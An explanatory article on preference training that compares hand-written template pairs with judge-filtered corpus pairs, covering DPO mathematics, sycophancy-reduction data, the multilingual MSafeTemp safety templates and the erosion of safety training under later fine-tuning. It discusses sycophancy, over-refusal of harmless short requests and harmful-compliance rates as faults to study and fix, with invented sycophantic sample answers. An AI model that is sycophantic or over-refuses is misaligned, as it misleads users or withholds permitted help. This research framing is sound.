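# Hand-written template pairs and filtered corpus pairs in preference training

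## Preference pairs and the two ways to obtain them

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked better (the chosen answer) and one marked worse (the rejected answer). Developers usually run this stage after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers and uses no rejected answers. In preference training, the model instead learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

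Preference pairs come from two main sources. An author can write a pattern with blanks and fill them in, which gives template pairs, or a developer can select answers from a large collection by a score or a rule, which gives corpus pairs. Template sets tend to be smaller than corpus sets, but the contrast between the two answers in a pair is sharper and more reliable. For anyone who wants to change one habit of a model, a practical question is how far a few hundred template pairs can replace several thousand corpus pairs.

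Learning from comparisons predates chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned to score well under a reward consistent with those choices. Human comparisons of texts followed. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, list 92,858 pairs in OpenAI's summarisation data and 118,263 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. For their own collection, they replaced the human labellers with GPT-4, which graded four answers to each of 63,967 prompts, yielding 340,025 pairs. By contrast, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 curated examples. They concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, so it needs only a little tuning data to answer well. LIMA used supervised fine-tuning with no preference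 pairs, and it was compared with chatbots from April 2023. The result is now dated, but people still cite it when someone proposes a small dataset.

### From a comparison to a training signal

To learn from a comparison, an algorithm needs a rule that connects "this answer is better" to a number. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

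$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer (w for "winning"), $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore treats preferences as noisy, so even a clearly better answer sometimes loses.

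A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the whole set of pairs. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a given prompt doesn't change it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero level of the reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. This matters for filtering data, because a score of 7 on one prompt need not mean the same as a score of 7 on another. The gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt does have a meaning under the model.

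In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first trains the reward model and then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removes the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from a known fact about the penalised problem. Its best solution takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

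$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the reward of one answer from the reward of another to the same prompt, as Bradley–Terry requires, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only quantities a computer can read off the two models:

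$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \beta\,\big(\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model at the start of training, usually produced by SFT. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is above 1 if training has made the answer more probable and below 1 if it has made it less probable. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective ties the model to the reference.

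The quantity $m_\theta$ inside $\sigma$ is the implicit margin, which measures how much more the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen, relative to the reference model, than that of the rejected answer. At the first step the trained model and the reference are identical, so every pair has an implicit margin of zero and contributes the same loss, $\log 2$ or about 0.69, however easy or hard it looks to a reader. Training then raises the margins, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in the gradient than pairs it already orders correctly.

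A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference before the loss flattens out. Suppose the implicit margin of a pair is to reach 2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 88%. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$, they must grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, roughly half a billion. Because the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens (words or pieces of words), this growth amounts to a shift of about 10% per token when spread over two answers of a hundred tokens each.

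The external margin is the difference between the scores that a judge or a separate reward model gives to the chosen and the rejected answer. It is fixed before training starts. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) plotted the implicit and external margins against each other on the UltraFeedback data and found a weak correlation. Some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external one, which means the outside scorer strongly favoured the answer labelled as rejected. (They leave $\beta$ out of the implicit margin, which rescales it without changing the order of the pairs.) Implicit margins from two models of different size, by contrast, agreed well with each other. The choice of margin therefore affects which pairs a developer keeps when filtering.

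The loss constrains how probable the two answers are relative to each other, but not how probable each one is. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that both answers may become less probable even while their ratio moves in the preferred direction, so correct ordering does not establish that the model writes better answers. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" when the chosen answer becomes less probable.

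### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to reduce an assistant's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that adding a user's wrong guess to a question ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London.") raised error rates, both in ordinary models and in models trained for warmth. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) used DPO to reduce sycophancy in two small open models, by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B-IT. The rest of this example, including its numbers, is invented.

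The developer can choose between two datasets. Source A consists of 200 template pairs, made from 20 templates with 10 fillings each. Source B consists of 6,000 corpus pairs, filtered from 60,000 candidates. Each candidate is a request in which the user states or assumes something false, with answers by two other language models. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 10, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least 1.5 points (the selection threshold) were kept. Here is one full pair of each kind.

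| | Source A: a template pair | Source B: a corpus pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | I read that lightning never strikes the same place twice. That's right, isn't it? | planning my daughter's 7th birthday, 12 kids, saturday 2 to 5. since sugar makes them hyper I want the cake right at the end so the parents deal with it lol. can you do a rough schedule |
| Chosen | No, that's a myth. Lightning can strike the same place many times, and tall buildings often take several strikes a year. | Here's a rough plan. 2:00 arrivals and free play. 2:30 treasure hunt. 3:15 sandwiches and fruit. 3:45 musical statues, then pass the parcel. 4:30 cake. 5:00 home time. One small thing: controlled studies haven't found that sugar makes children hyperactive, so you can move the cake earlier if that suits you. |
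| Rejected | Yes, that's right. Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | Great idea to save the cake for last, the sugar rush will be the parents' problem! 2:00 welcome and craft table. 2:30 party games. 3:30 pizza. 4:15 presents. 4:40 cake and goodbyes. Have a fantastic party! |
| Scores | None; the author decided which answer is better | 8.4 against 6.7, an external margin of 1.7 |

The first pair comes from a template. The prompt is "I read that [false claim]. That's right, isn't it?", the chosen answer is "No, that's a myth. [Correction]", and the rejected answer is "Yes, that's right. [False claim]". *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested models with a similar template, a fixed text in which a professor of mathematics agrees with a claim, and the claim was an incorrect sum.

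### Five differences between the sources

The pairs differ most visibly in how sharp the contrast is. The two answers in the template pair differ almost only in that one agrees and the other corrects, and the first word already separates them. In the corpus pair, the correction is one sentence among many. The replies also differ in their games, food and tone, so we can't tell from the label whether the judge rewarded the remark about sugar or the treasure hunt. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe this as a credit assignment problem, because training might pick up any irrelevant difference within a pair. They measured the overlap between the answers in a pair as the share of distinct tokens common to both. The overlap was 43% when a stronger model minimally revised the trained model's own answer, and 18% for judged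 pairs taken from other models. Of the four datasets they built on the same 32,000 prompts, the minimally revised one gave the best results.

A pair can differ greatly in quality without being sharp in this sense. *DCRM* (2025) measures the distinction by dividing a pair's reward margin by the distance between its answers, counted in both edits and probability. A brilliant answer paired with gibberish has a large margin but also a large distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the data may teach coarse habits of refusal or format and little about subtle truthfulness. Too little difference is also a problem. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports trouble with a batch of GPT-judged pairs, possibly because most of the models that wrote the answers were very capable, which left little meaningful contrast on average. Other pairs in the same project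 matched answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. This restored the contrast but introduced a length bias, since the larger model also wrote more.

Label noise follows partly from this, because people find close contests hard to judge. In the summarisation study by Rafailov and colleagues, human raters agreed 65% of the time when the two systems were nearly matched and 87% when one was plainly worse. Machine scorers disagree too. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran an independent reward model over five open DPO collections, and in four of them it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80% of the pairs. The second scorer also makes errors, so a disagreement does not prove the label wrong. But at that rate, about 12,000 to 18,000 of the 60,000 candidates behind source B would have disputed labels,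 and the threshold exists largely to remove them. Source A has almost no random noise, because the author knows which claim is false, but its errors are systematic. One badly worded template spoils ten pairs, or 5% of the set.

Prompts vary far more in a corpus than in a set of templates. Source A has 200 prompts but only 20 sentence shapes, and the false claim is easy to see in all of them. In source B, people make their mistakes in the middle of requests for party schedules. The LIMA experiments suggest that this variety matters, at least in SFT. With 2,000 examples each, a model trained on varied questions from Stack Exchange clearly outscored one trained on wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not clean because the two websites differ in other ways. Some kinds of request are also rare in a corpus. Djuhera and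 colleagues found that requests for information make up 49% of UltraFeedback, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each account for only 2 to 6% of the general collections they examined, so a request for a birthday schedule would be rare there.

Pairs also differ in how far their answers are from what the model would write itself. An answer is on-policy if it was sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. In *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition, under which even samples from the model's starting version are off-policy once training has changed it. Template answers are off-policy because a person wrote them, while corpus answers can be either. For *OffSeeker* (2026), a research agent, the developers sampled several attempts per task from the fine-tuned model,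 paired the two best with the two worst, and kept about 21,000 pairs. UltraFeedback draws on a pool of 17 other models, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of its winning answers come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve. A chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so a model whose own answers rate nine out of ten may get worse by learning from answers that rate an eight. Distance can also slow learning. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) argues that DPO may stall when the chosen answers are very improbable for the model, and proposes a round of SFT beforehand to make them likelier. Rafailov and colleagues similarly recommend fitting a reference model to the chosen answers first when no suitable one exists.

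Finally, the two sources require different resources. Template pairs take human thought, and Zhou and colleagues name the mental effort of writing good examples as the main limitation of their approach. A corpus mostly takes computation. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 because money, time and annotators' knowledge limit human labelling. Source B needs 120,000 scores before training begins, and each pass through the finished set covers thirty times as many pairs as a pass through source A. However, the developer can later filter the same 60,000 candidates for a different purpose, whereas twenty templates about false beliefs are useful only for that topic.

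### Source and size are separate questions

In the example, the template set is small and the corpus set is large, which is common but not necessary. The same 20 templates with 300 fillings each would give 6,000 template pairs, and a language model can supply the fillings and even the answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses an instruction with a slot, "Please write a paragraph that refutes the belief that {misconception}", which can produce any number of refutations from a long enough list of misconceptions. Conversely, a stricter threshold would cut the 60,000 candidates down to 200 corpus pairs. Deng and colleagues did something similar when they trained on a tenth of UltraFeedback.

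So there are four possible datasets, and comparing 200 template pairs with 6,000 corpus pairs changes both the source and the size. If the template pairs did better, the reason might be their sharpness, or that 200 pairs of any kind disturb the model less. If the corpus pairs did better, the reason might be their varied prompts or the number of training steps. Separating these explanations would require training the same model on all four datasets and testing it on the same questions. No published experiment seems to have done this for preference pairs, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from studies that vary one property within a single source and studies that use SFT or reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

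LIMA is a case of the first kind. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of filtered Stack Exchange examples, a sixteenfold increase left its graded quality flat. Removing the quality filter while keeping the number of examples the same lowered the score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 example dialogues to the 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%. These findings concern style and helpfulness as human or machine graders perceive them. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared 1,000 LIMA examples with 1,000 task-specific examples and found that the task-specific examples led to much higher accuracy on the task. On grade-school mathematics, the LIMA-style model gave many wrong answers but had the higher win rate when a grader compared the two models' replies.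 This is a worrying result for an assistant that is supposed to tell people when they are mistaken, because a pleasant wrong answer is the fault the developer set out to remove.

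## How template pairs are written and what they teach

Before writing template pairs, an author has to decide which behaviour should change and how to recognise the change. The rule should be specific enough that two people could apply it to the same answer and reach the same verdict. "When a user asks the assistant to confirm a false belief, the assistant calls it false and gives the correct fact" meets this standard, but "less sycophantic" is too loose. The rule should also cover related cases, such as a user asking the assistant to confirm something true, because the pairs will affect those cases even if the author didn't consider them.

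### From a rule to a finished pair

The writer then drafts the pattern, which fixes most of the wording and leaves slots for the rest, each with a type. In source A of the invented example, the slot in "I read that [false claim]. That's right, isn't it?" takes a complete clause that is definitely false, and the slot in the chosen answer takes a correction of that same claim. If the type is so loose that someone fills the first slot with a contested opinion, the model learns from the pair to call opinions myths.

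The template writer can list the fillings by hand or ask a language model for them. Pasting them into the pattern as plain strings works tolerably in English but badly in many other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) built a set of safety prompts from templates in up to 60 languages and found that direct substitution produced ungrammatical text, because case endings and particles depend on the word that fills the slot. Neuwinger and colleagues instead had a language model write each full prompt around the chosen filling.

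The author can write both of the pair's answers into the pattern, as in source A, or write the prompt and have a model produce one or both answers.

The last step is to check the pairs. Some checks apply to single pairs: whether the claim is false, the correction is true, and the sentence reads naturally. Others apply to the whole set, and authors skip these more easily. One simple check is to hide the prompts and try to pick out the chosen answers. Anybody could do this with source A. If its other patterns resemble the one about lightning, the chosen answers begin with "No" and the rejected ones with "Yes", so a model can get all 200 pairs right by always contradicting the user.

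The remedy is to add pairs in which the claim is true and the labels are reversed. For "I read that octopuses have three hearts. That's right, isn't it?", the chosen answer confirms the claim and the rejected answer calls it a myth. If half the pairs are like this, "No" is the right opening only half the time, and the model has to distinguish true claims from false ones to do better than chance.

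*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used this kind of balance. It took true and false claims from public language-processing datasets and put each one in a fixed template where a user gives an opinion on it. The target response was the correct verdict, regardless of the user's opinion. The study also dropped claims that the model could not judge correctly when the prompt left out the user's opinion. This is sensible, because a model can't learn to keep a correct answer it doesn't have. A short round of fine-tuning on these examples reduced sycophancy on prompts outside the training data. Because the study used SFT, its result supports the prompt design more than the use of pairs.

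### What a small edit isolates

A simplified reward model makes the effect of an edit visible. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where the features in $\phi$ might be correctness, length, warmth and the opening word. Write $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ for the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss, with learning rate $\eta$, then changes the weights by

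$$\Delta w = \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot \Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

If a feature has the same value in both answers, its entry in $\Delta\phi$ is zero and its weight doesn't change. Small edits are useful because they change fewer features, and so fewer weights. If an irrelevant feature differs at random, sometimes higher in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one, the changes to its weight roughly cancel, but only over many pairs. Training on corpus pairs depends on this averaging.

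Training reinforces any feature that always accompanies the chosen answer, whether or not the author intended it. In the lightning pair, the chosen answer is correct, but it also opens with "No" and has 21 words to the rejected answer's 10. If every pair has these differences, the weights for correctness, contradiction and length all rise, and nothing in the data separates them. The author can separate them by hand, for instance by adding a false supporting detail to the rejected answer so that both answers are about the same length. A real network has no such tidy list of features, but the same problem arises.

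In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), which uses a language model instead of templates to make small edits. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each of their 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer for clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

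Two comparison datasets used a judge to pick the better of two finished answers. In a fourth dataset, which controlled for the strength of the editor, the stronger model wrote the chosen answers from scratch instead of making small edits.

The benchmark was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which the model scored 41.45% before this training. For each training run, the table gives the largest gain, in percentage points, among 18 checkpoints. It includes DPO, which only widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and APO-zero, an objective from the same paper that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

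| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | Best gain with DPO | Best gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small revision by a stronger model (CLAIR) | The model's own | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Better of two of the model's own answers | The worse one | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Better of two answers by other models | The worse one | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| New answer by a stronger model (control) | The model's own | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

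The cleanest comparison is between the first and last rows, because a stronger model wrote the chosen answers in both. The small revisions scored 5.55 points higher with DPO and 9.35 points higher with APO-zero, which is good evidence that uncontrolled differences do harm.

The case against judged pairs is weaker. With plain DPO, pairs of the model's own answers gained far more than the revisions did. With APO-zero the revisions led, but on a second version of the benchmark the lead shrank to 5.95 against 5.35. These figures also come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the benchmark itself, which inflates every result. Averaged over all checkpoints, training on the revisions with DPO left the model 1.68 points worse than before, possibly because DPO, after its first steps, behaved much like an objective that lowers the probability of both answers (likelihood displacement).

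Revision did not become the standard method in later work. *DCRM* turned the idea into a ratio for ranking existing pairs. *Olmo 3* created contrast by pairing a large model's answers with a small model's, without any editing, which looks more like the control set than like CLAIR. In the control set, however, the rejected answers were the trained model's own, and pushing a model away from its own fluent text may be part of what went wrong. A small edit is therefore one way to make the contrast useful, and probably the safest for an author with only a few hundred pairs, because irrelevant differences are less likely to average out in so small a set.

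### Ten fillings are not ten examples

Source A has 20 patterns, with ten pairs from each. Pairs from the same pattern share the prompt's frame, the openings of both answers and any flaw in the wording, so by the tenth pair there is little left to learn about that pattern.

Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Suppose $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, and any two observations from the same group have correlation $\rho$. Each observation then shares part of its variation with $m-1$ others, which multiplies the variance of the overall average by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. The average is only as precise as one over a smaller number of independent observations, the effective sample size:

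$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, 200 pairs in groups of 10 are equivalent to $200 / 8.2$, or about 24, independent pairs. The 0.8 is an assumption. The equivalent number would be 71 with a correlation of 0.2, and 20, the number of patterns, with a correlation of 1.

The formula is most useful for deciding what to write next. At a correlation of 0.8, doubling the fillings for the original 20 patterns from 10 to 20 each raises the effective size only from 24.4 to 24.7. Adding more fillings can never raise it above $20 / 0.8 = 25$. Writing 20 new patterns with 10 fillings each adds the same number of pairs as the doubling but raises the effective size to 48.8.

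Training a network differs from taking an average, and there is no standard way to measure $\rho$ for preference pairs. An author could estimate it by comparing the weight updates that two pairs produce, or by checking how often a trained model gets both right, but the answer would also depend on what the author wants to know. Ten fillings of a template provide little evidence about whether the model will correct a false belief worded differently, but rather more about whether it will correct beliefs about lightning, sharks and the Great Wall of China in the same wording. So $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is useful as a caution about how to count pairs, but its exact value isn't very reliable.

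### MSafeTemp, a template set with over a million prompts

Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp to teach models to refuse harmful requests in languages other than English. They started with 2,500 English prompts, called seeds, from an existing safety collection. For each seed, a language model found the words that made the request harmful, usually one to three, and replaced them with typed slots. A different model checked that the resulting template made sense. The first model then translated the wording around the slots, and a judge checked the translation. Adding two paraphrases of each template gave every seed three templates in each of 44 languages. Each template received five fillings, so a seed could yield up to 15 harmful prompts per language.

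They stopped at these numbers because more paraphrases or fillings brought diminishing gains in the prompts' diversity and quality. We can't infer from this how much a model would have learned from a sixth filling.

The fillings are varied by most measures. Within one template, a slot received on average 4.94 fillings, of which 4.86 were different. However, language models use some names more often than others. Elena was the most common first name, making up 2.7% of all names and appearing in 30 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues think this is harmless, because a character's name does not affect whether a request is dangerous.

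Each template also takes harmless fillings, such as a prop knife, a chess opening or a natural fertiliser. The small edit here is in the prompt, so two requests share almost all their words but call for opposite responses, and the template's wording no longer predicts a refusal. This is the same remedy as adding true claims to source A. Producing the harmless fillings was the hard part of the work. For the training seeds, the judge rejected only about 1% of the harmful fillings but 48% of the candidates meant to be harmless. In a separate set of 200 test seeds, about three quarters of the rejected candidates meant to be harmless were still unsafe.

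Safety specialists who checked the labels had the same difficulty. They were native or fluent speakers and made 600 judgements in 11 languages, confirming 91% of the "harmful" labels and 65% of the "benign" ones. They called 19% of the benign labels wrong and were unsure about or skipped the rest. A common objection was that a softened or fictional version still read as harmful. Results differed greatly between languages. Raters confirmed 79 of 80 labels in both English and German, but only 24 of 40 in Croatian. Each language had only one or two raters, so the low Croatian figure could reflect a strict rater as easily as a bad translation. A wrong benign label matters for training because it can produce a pair in which a helpful answer to a dubious request is preferred to a refusal.

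#### Counting seeds instead of rows

The training part of MSafeTemp has 1,473,095 prompts, all derived from 2,000 seeds. Neuwinger and colleagues put all prompts from a given seed in either the training data or the test data, so that no model was tested on a prompt from a seed it had trained on. Because many prompts share a seed, they also computed uncertainty by resampling whole seeds.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effective sample size in testing. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with 13.7% of about 170,000 translated harmful prompts from the separate set of 200 seeds, with a 95% interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. About 2,000 independent prompts would give an interval of that width. By the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.1 between two descendants of one seed. This is well below the 0.8 assumed for source A, which makes sense for groups that span three wordings and dozens of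 languages. The fillings also mattered, since most of the unsafe answers came from templates on which a model gave unsafe answers with some fillings and safe answers with others. Even with this low correlation, the effective sample size is just over 1% of the row count.

#### A shortcut in short requests

Harmless fillings did not remove every shortcut. Almost all the seeds and their harmless counterparts are elaborate scenarios. Neuwinger and colleagues noticed that short task requests, such as "Write..." or "Explain...", would appear in their safety data almost only with refusals.

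If a hypothetical training set contains 1,000 short requests and 950 of them end in a refusal, a model can be right on 95% of them by refusing every short request, whatever its subject. After training, it may refuse even a short request for a poem about autumn. This is over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and here the resemblance is only in length and sentence form.

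They added the missing combination. A language model rewrote short harmful prompts into harmless requests with the same frame, keeping sensitive words where they sounded natural. A second model removed any request that was harmful or wasn't a direct task, and the first model answered the rest. An author working on a small set can do the same by listing the prompts' features, such as length, mood, topic and punctuation, and checking that each one occurs with both kinds of answer.

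#### What the training runs found

Neuwinger and colleagues first used SFT on refusals and harmless answers, mixed with general instruction data, and then used DPO. The DPO pairs combined the two sources, with prompts from templates and most answers from the model itself. The model answered each harmful prompt three times and each harmless prompt twice, and also produced one refusal when instructed to. For harmful prompts, each pair had a refusal as the chosen answer and an unsafe answer as the rejected one. For harmless prompts, the chosen answer was helpful and the rejected one was a needless refusal. If the model had not refused a harmless prompt by itself, the pair used the instructed refusal.

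The table shows results for three released models, in percent. The two safety columns are averages over 60 languages. The test prompts came from the 200 seeds not used in training. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model and stage | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, as released | 10.3 | 10.3 | 63.3 |
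| after SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 50.3 |
| after SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, as released | 21.5 | 2.7 | 83.0 |
| after SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 75.6 |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 15.9 | 4.5 | 84.0 |
| after SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 68.5 |

SFT accounts for most of the drop in harmful compliance, but it also made all three models refuse more harmless prompts. DPO mainly reversed that increase in refusals, which is unsurprising given the composition of the pairs. After SFT, Apertus almost never complied with a harmful prompt, so most harmful prompts gave no unsafe answer to reject. Of its 58,272 pairs, 53,184 concerned harmless prompts and trained the model to answer. Developers who sample answers from a model that already behaves well will often face this shortage of unsafe answers, because the model no longer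 makes the mistake that the rejected answer is supposed to show.

The gains were nearly as large in languages absent from training. The losses in mathematics, between 7 and 16 points, persisted after DPO, and Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the quality of their general instruction data is the cause. The refusal column needs some caution, since raters disputed some of the benign labels and some of the counted refusals may have been reasonable. The table compares each model with its own earlier state, so without a run on the same number of safety prompts from an ordinary corpus, we can't say how much of the improvement came from the templates.

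### Who should write the chosen answer

In source A, the author wrote every chosen answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026) tried something similar for refusals but gave it up. They were using DPO to train Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model from the video platform Bilibili. In one version of the safety pairs, the chosen answer was a refusal from a human-written collection. In the other, the model wrote its own refusal in response to a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). The rejected answer came from the model after SFT.

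They adopted the model's own refusals. The human-written ones had high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. For an answer of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each token as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely options. According to Li and colleagues, training towards such text inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of abilities the model had before. The self-generated refusals did not have these side effects. The technical report gives no scores for the comparison, so the size of the effects is unknown. For instruction following, the same team did construct and label pairs by hand, and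 they describe length control as a success. Their objection is thus to answers that are foreign to the model, and human authorship is only one way to end up with those.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that a fixed refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" forms an isolated habit in the model, easy to learn and easy to overwrite. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, and compared this with training on a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, including on new harmful prompts, so by this measure learning to refuse looked the same as learning to recite an arbitrary sentence. Responses that discussed the particular request did not collapse into a single string.

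They also measured the size of the gradient that each kind of answer produced at the model's output layer. It was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, 26.2 for a fixed explanation and 7.3 for responses tailored to the prompt. The measurement used a single batch of four prompts. It also can't separate the effect of length from that of wording, because tailored responses differ from stock ones in both. The result is consistent with the complaint about human-written refusals in the Index report, since improbable text requires larger changes to the weights.

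For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models with SFT on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on 10,000 more harmless ones to see how much of the safety training remained. The figures are the percentage of responses that were harmful before and after this second round.

| Target answer for harmful prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
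| Stock refusals | 49.3 → 74.8 | 23.9 → 86.5 | 41.9 → 79.8 |
| Ordinary responses of the instruction-tuned version | 46.5 → 63.8 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 37.7 → 68.7 |
| Explanations of why the request is harmful | 28.8 → 58.7 | 10.5 → 70.1 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Stock refusals ended up worst in every column and explanations ended up best, partly because the explanations started lower. If retention means how little a model loses, ordinary responses did best for Qwen and Mistral, where harmful answers rose by 17 and 55 points, compared with 30 and 60 for explanations. All nine models lost a good deal. Perplexity predicted the loss moderately well within each setting (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67) but poorly across all settings together (0.28), so low perplexity is a reasonable filter for candidate answers but doesn't guarantee a small loss.

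A second experiment used DPO on 10,000 prompts. One arm used the pairs from a public safety dataset. The other built each pair from 50 answers sampled from the model, using separate scoring models for helpfulness and harm. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, harmful responses were 2 to 4 points lower with the sampled pairs, a small gain. Neither arm contained hand-written template answers. The evidence that the effect of training on stock answers fades quickly comes from SFT, and applying it to template pairs is an inference.

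For source A, these findings suggest that the author should write the prompt patterns and let the model write the answers. The author also writes a system prompt such as "If the user states something false, correct it in one or two sentences". The model answers each prompt twice, once with this instruction and once with an instruction to agree. The training pairs omit both instructions. The chosen answers are then in the model's own style and vary with the claim, instead of repeating a fixed phrase such as "No, that's a myth".

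Sampling both answers from the model gives the author less control over what differs within a pair, but the CLAIR figures suggest that the loss is modest. Two answers sampled from the same model shared 39% of their tokens, compared with 43% for an answer and its deliberate minimal revision, and the sampled pairs gave the larger gain with DPO. The author still has to write the correction when the model doesn't know the fact, and always has to read the sampled answers, because a fluent correction can be wrong.

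## How a corpus is filtered and what a threshold keeps

An author can read all 200 template pairs before training, but a developer with 60,000 candidate pairs from a corpus won't read them all and relies instead on a scoring model and a few numerical rules to choose which to keep. These rules determine what the kept pairs have in common, which is also what the model being trained can learn from them.

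### From prompts to kept pairs

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe the whole procedure for two bilingual Japanese-English models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They took most of the prompts at random from their SFT data, which covers chat, mathematics, code and other tasks, and added one collection of safety-related requests. The SFT version of each model then wrote four answers to every prompt, so each model had its own dataset of on-policy answers.

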